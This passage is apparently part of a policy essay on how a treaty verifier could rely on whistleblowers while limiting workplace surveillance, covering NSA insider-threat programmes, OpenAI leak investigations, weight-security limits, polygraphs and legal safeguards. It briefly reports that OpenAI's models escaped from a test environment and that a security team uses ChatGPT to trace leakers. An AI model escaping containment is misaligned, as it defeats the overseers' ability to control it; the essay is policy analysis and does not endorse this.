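| MIRI draft | Clear for chips, vague for research | Often not | Depends on the country | Leaders would encourage it |

Vague offences are dangerous because almost anyone could be guilty of one. "Owning more than 16 H100-equivalents without registering them" is fairly clear, but "research that makes general-purpose AI more capable" could describe a lot of ordinary computer science. The agreement could therefore offer rewards for information about hidden chips, buildings and large training runs, but not for accusations about what an individual is researching. The verifier would receive fewer tips about small experiments,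 but I think that is acceptable because a group that wants to build a frontier model will eventually need more chips.

Informants' anonymity is harder to give up, because naming a whistleblower could get her killed. The SEC also protects its sources' identities, so secret accusers don't always lead to persecution. But a prison sentence should require evidence that the defendant can see and challenge, such as the chips, the training records or a witness willing to testify. The court should acquit if the only evidence is one anonymous colleague's accusation.

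Due process also makes lying less attractive. Bergemann points out that a malicious report does less harm when officials investigate it carefully before punishing anyone. But an investigation can be expensive and humiliating even for someone it clears. Investigators should keep the suspect's name confidential, and employers shouldn't be able to fire someone solely because of an unproven tip.

Rotblat doubted the wisdom of rewards but wanted a legal duty to report. The evidence from Spain makes me worry more about the duty than about rewards. People can ignore a reward, but someone who can go to prison for staying silent has a reason to report every doubtful case, and perhaps to name extra people to be safe. The agreement could give everyone the right to report and impose a duty only on people with formal responsibility, such as the director of a registered data centre who discovers undeclared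 chips there.

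## Would reliance on insiders mean more or less surveillance at work?

Voluntary reports could make some surveillance unnecessary. If an engineer tells the verifier which cluster ran a forbidden training job and on which night, inspectors can ask for only that cluster's records for that night. Without her report, they might have to search a whole company's files and messages. Scher calls whistleblowers "minimally invasive", but fears that some other measures could lead to "surveillance overreach".

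Reliance on insiders could also increase surveillance at work. A company that fears being reported might read its employees' messages and limit what each of them can see. A verifier that gets few tips might also demand monitoring software, interviews and auditors. Nobody has measured either effect for an AI agreement, but intelligence agencies and AI companies have some relevant experience.

A secret state project would probably watch its staff about as closely with or without a whistleblower programme, because it already has to worry about foreign spies. The programme could make more difference at ordinary AI companies, where staff have often had wide access to each other's work.

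### What the NSA did after Snowden

An insider-threat programme is a system for detecting employees who might steal, leak or sabotage something. In October 2011, after Chelsea Manning's leaks, President Obama ordered American agencies that handle classified information to set up such programmes. Edward Snowden still managed to copy many NSA documents less than two years later.

Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Snowden's leaks, describes the agency's response in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Two authorised people had to approve decisions about sensitive data and high-risk tasks. The agency monitored staff for unusual behaviour, and independent auditors looked for breaches of the security rules. But in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA hadn't fully implemented some of its new measures, and had failed to reduce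 the number of people with especially powerful access to its systems.

The NSA became good at tracing leaks. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor, printed a secret report about Russian hacking and mailed it to a news website. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and Winner's work computer showed that she had been in contact with the website. The FBI arrested her before the article appeared. An engineer in a secret AI project who printed a list of undeclared chips would have to expect to be traced and arrested too.

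The 2011 order bars insider-threat programmes from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing, but monitoring software collects protected messages along with everything else. In 2014 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies told Congress that CIA security staff had read congressional emails about whistleblower complaints during routine monitoring of government computers.

The Food and Drug Administration went further in 2010, when it began secretly monitoring the computers of five of its scientists to find out who had leaked a manufacturer's confidential information. Some of the scientists had told Congress that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The monitoring software gathered about 80,000 pages, including messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. An inspector general later found that the agency had reasonable concerns about leaks but should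 have first considered whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate and lawful.

### Leak investigations at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees thought the company was too open. Anyone who could access its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Employees told top managers and the board that foreign governments could get hold of its technology fairly easily. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees also emailed warnings to executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. The executives ignored the warnings and said the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time.

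In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing says he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI therefore had good reason to tighten security. It has restricted access to sensitive work, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, AsiaOne reports.

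Tighter security can also catch people who talk to outside safety experts. After a news article in September described the design of a new OpenAI model, the company suspected a leak. Its security team called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its models to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October.

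OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. An OpenAI spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the models' escape, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

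OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers fear that the company's handling of the dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, but nobody has measured this. Even if their account is right, California's SB 53 might not help them, because it protects reports to certain authorities and people inside the company, but not reports to an outside researcher or a non-profit evaluator. The same problem could arise with the external auditors that AI companies have promised the White House, so staff will need to know in advance what they may tell the auditors.

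AI could make leak investigations much cheaper. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI's security team is said to trace a leak:

1. Staff paste a news article into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages.
2. The system looks for files or conversations that contain the published information.
3. It lists who had access to them and suggests possible sources.

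This account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the system has caught anyone. But a company with such a tool could paste in an inspection request from an AI verifier. If the request mentioned a warehouse and a delivery date that only four people had discussed on Slack, the company might identify the whistleblower within minutes. The verifier should therefore say as little as possible about why it wants to inspect a site.

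OpenAI investigated suspected leaks and spying. None of these cases involved a reward for whistleblowers, so they are weak evidence that rewards would lead to more surveillance. They are better evidence that companies will have the means to identify whistleblowers, whatever their reason for acquiring those means.

### Keeping models in and letting reports out

An AI agreement also depends on good security. If a spy copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, a rival gets the model without training it. RAND describes five levels of security for weights, and the highest is meant to withstand the most capable spy agencies, which can put more than a thousand people on an operation. At that level, AI Frontiers expects computers with no connection to the outside world, rooms where phones are banned, and continual monitoring of staff.

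These precautions would make whistleblowing harder. Someone who can't bring a phone to work can't photograph an illegal cluster, and someone who sees only a small part of a project may not realise that it breaks the agreement. At Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory, staff also had to report any contact with people outside their usual circles. A modern version of that rule could force a whistleblower to tell her employer that she had met the verifier.

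The conflict is easier to resolve for weights than for ideas, because weights are so large that a limit on outgoing data can help protect them without anyone reading employees' messages. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. If each employee could send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, one employee would need 200 days to copy the model. A report with photographs might be 10 megabytes, a thousandth of the daily limit. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting outgoing data in a similar way to protect its weights.

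A better training method might fit in a paragraph, so a company that wants to stop people from sharing it has to control who knows it or read what people send. An agreement to stop AI research would have to protect such ideas too, since a hidden project could use them.

Strict precautions may affect only a small part of a company's staff. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the best model, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules. A company could isolate those groups without reading everyone else's email.

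Some laws try to reconcile secrecy with reporting. The SEC forbids companies to impede people from contacting it, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring employees interviewed in internal investigations to sign a statement that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the statement had stopped from reporting, but considered the threat itself a violation.

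An AI agreement could copy this rule and specify what people may reveal. For example, it could always let staff tell the verifier where a cluster is, how many chips it has and how large a training run was, but forbid them to hand over weights or code. Those facts would be enough to start an inspection, and a spy would gain little from pretending to be a whistleblower.

### What would the verifier collect?

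Scher would use whistleblowers mainly to find covert projects, and monitoring mainly to check organisations the verifier already knows about. Tips would then add to the monitoring at known companies rather than replace it. The table lists the measures that affect employees most directly.

| Measure | Information collected | Who collects it | What it adds to voluntary tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Activity on researchers' work devices | The employer's systems, which inspectors oversee | May catch forbidden work when all the staff stay silent |
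| Employment tracking | Where people with relevant skills work | The treaty's technical body, with help from governments | May reveal that a group of experts has disappeared |
| Interviews | Answers about past and present work | American and Chinese interviewers | Reaches people who would never volunteer information |
| Polygraphs | Breathing, pulse and sweating during questions | Examiners working for the verifier | A weak reason to investigate someone further |
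| Embedded auditors | What the auditors see and hear at work | Full-time staff from the United States and China | Regular observation, and someone for employees to approach |
| Signed statements | Assurances from five or more employees that no forbidden research is under way | The organisation, which sends them to the verifier | Forces some people to refuse or lie |

**Monitoring software** is already common in companies and classified government offices, but foreign inspectors don't normally oversee it. Scher suggests analysing the data automatically to preserve privacy. False alarms would still expose some people's private work, because somebody would have to look into each one. If the verifier monitored 5,000 researchers for 230 working days a year, and the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand days of work, it would produce about 1,150 false alarms a year.

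A researcher could also avoid the software by using a personal laptop. To prevent this, Scher suggests making some people work in secure rooms without personal devices, and checking their network activity and their entry and exit records. He ranks this last among the 12 measures for known organisations. The measure would also make whistleblowing harder, since a researcher in such a room would have trouble saving evidence or sending a message.

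**Employment tracking** needs much less information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly suspected a secret bomb project. A verifier could similarly notice if 30 experts in AI training left their jobs for a company nobody had heard of. But people also leave work to raise children or care for their parents, and they shouldn't have to explain this to a foreign government. A verifier's list of experts would also help spies recruit them.

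Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which began paying former Soviet weapons scientists in 1994 to do peaceful research. The work kept them in contact with other scientists and made them less likely to work for a country that wanted a bomb. An AI agreement would put many researchers out of work, and a similar program could employ them. The salary would give them a reason to stay in touch, so the verifier wouldn't need to watch them as closely.

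**Interviews** have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Scher and colleagues would allow a researcher's own government to oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. Oversight could protect researchers from bullying or recruitment by a foreign power, but few researchers would report their government in front of one of its officials. Iraq's weapons scientists often refused to talk to UN inspectors in 2002 and 2003 without an official or a tape recorder present. An independent lawyer could prevent misconduct with less risk to the researcher.

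**Embedded auditors** would work full-time inside selected organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but they can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors had been on site for years, found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's lid. An auditor at an AI company would find it even harder to understand every experiment, so talking to staff would be an important part of the job. As with the secured visits that Baker and colleagues propose, employees would be safer if auditors routinely spoke to everyone.

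**Signed statements** are the cheapest measure. They resemble an American law that makes chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent violator, partly because the organisation could choose five signatories who know nothing. If 20 of a project's 287 staff knew about a violation and the verifier picked the five signatories at random, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of them knew. That person might still sign, which would be an offence and give them another reason to keep quiet. The agreement should therefore let people withdraw a false statement in confidence without punishment.

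### Can a polygraph find a violator?

The CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all their staff. In 2003 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, published a review of the evidence on polygraphs, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. It found that tests about a specific incident, such as a theft, can distinguish lies from the truth at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly. It concluded that polygraphs are not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees for security.

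The council illustrated this with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed a more accurate test than it thought likely in practice.

| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| To accuse few innocent people | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

A verifier that screened AI researchers would have the same problem. If it treated 1,600 innocent people as suspects, it would lose the goodwill of the people it needed tips from. If it flagged fewer people to avoid this, most violators would pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

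Scher argues that even an unreliable lie-detection test could usefully prompt further investigation, and he would sponsor research into better ones. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would make interviews more useful, but don't recommend developing it because of the potential for abuse. I think they are right. A government with a reliable lie detector could ask everyone in a secret laboratory each month whether they had contacted the verifier. Voluntary reporting would then be nearly impossible, and the governments most willing to do this would probably be those whose projects most needed exposing.

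### How people respond to being watched

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples, with more than 23,000 workers in total, and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. Most of this research is about productivity rather than security, so it doesn't show whether monitoring prevents theft.

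Monitoring can also make people hide things. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a large mobile phone factory in China, where workers hid useful shortcuts when managers could see them working. When he put curtains around some production lines, the workers' output rose by 10 to 15%. AI researchers might stop writing down unusual but legal ideas if they know that inspectors read everything, which would leave the verifier with less to read.

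People who feel watched may also feel less responsible for their own behaviour. In an experiment described in *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and colleagues told some American workers that they would be monitored during a task, and those workers were more likely to cheat than the others. The researchers think that monitored people partly leave it to their employer to keep them honest. If this applies to reporting, an engineer might assume that monitoring software has already detected an illegal training run and decide that she doesn't need to report it. This is speculative, since cheating on a small task is very different from ignoring a treaty violation.

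There is less evidence on whether surveillance deters people from speaking up. A few months after Snowden's revelations, the writers' group PEN America surveyed more than 500 American writers, and about one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Worried writers may have been more likely to answer, and the respondents weren't employees deciding whether to report their boss. But an engineer considering whether to report a secret project has more to lose from one intercepted message than most writers do, so the effect on her could easily be larger.

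### Do outside rewards weaken internal reporting?

If people stopped telling managers about problems, companies would have less chance to fix honest mistakes, and might monitor staff more to make up for it. American companies raised this worry when the SEC was designing its reward programme. The worry has some theoretical support from Iwasaki's model, in which a large enough outside reward ends internal reporting.

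The available evidence is more reassuring, because most of the whistleblowers studied went to their employer first, even though they could earn a large reward by suing. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act and found that 18 of the 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company. In 2010, the National Whistleblower Center examined a larger set of such lawsuits and found that about 90% of the employees had first reported internally. However, the center campaigns for rewards, and neither study shows how many people would have reported internally without the reward.

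The details of the law probably matter more than whether a reward exists. If an employee reports internally and then contacts the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. Employees can therefore go to their company first without losing their place to somebody else. But the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, which gives employees a good reason to go to the SEC at once.

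An AI agreement would need a much shorter period than 120 days, because a forbidden training run could be over by then. A week might be enough for a company to correct an accidental breach. Nobody should have to warn a manager who may have ordered the violation, and the agreement shouldn't protect internal channels that don't work. OpenAI executives, for example, ignored the two employees who warned them about security.

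### Which safeguards would help?

**Narrow questions** limit what the verifier learns. Baker and colleagues would restrict interviews to a scope both sides have agreed on, and software could work similarly. In Scher's version of automated code review, an AI system reads a company's code and tells inspectors only whether it contains forbidden research. This works best for clear rules, such as the limit on training runs. Checking the vaguer rules on research could require inspectors to read a great deal.

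**Channels outside the employer's control** are more important for whistleblowers. The scientists at the Food and Drug Administration were vulnerable because they used monitored computers. A personal phone is safer, but the OpenAI case suggests that an employer may ask to see that too. An agreement could forbid employers from asking whether someone has contacted the verifier or searching for evidence of it. A spy might then claim that every suspicious message was a protected report, so an independent examiner could check the phone and tell the employer only about messages to anyone other than the verifier. The secured visits would avoid phones.

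**Deleting data** reduces the damage if a less scrupulous government comes to power or a spy breaks in. Baker and colleagues point out that AI auditors have an advantage over human inspectors here, because the verifier can wipe their memory of confidential information. But many whistleblowers take months to come forward, and quick deletion could destroy the evidence for their reports. The verifier could keep records of chip use for several years, since they reveal little about individuals, and delete personal messages after a few weeks unless they are part of an open investigation.

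Independent review would restrain those who monitor employees. The NSA's rule that two people must approve sensitive tasks could also apply to the security team. Before anyone searched an employee's messages, a reviewer from outside the company would have to agree that there was a good reason and that the search wouldn't expose a protected report. Under such a rule, the Food and Drug Administration would have had to explain why it wanted to capture its scientists' messages to Congress before it began, rather than after the scientists found out.

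These safeguards could work fairly well at a private company whose government wants the agreement to succeed. But in a secret state laboratory, the government running the project would also control the security team, the reviewers and the courts. An engineer there would be safest if she made no reports while at work and kept no evidence on any device, but the verifier would then have to rely on her memory.
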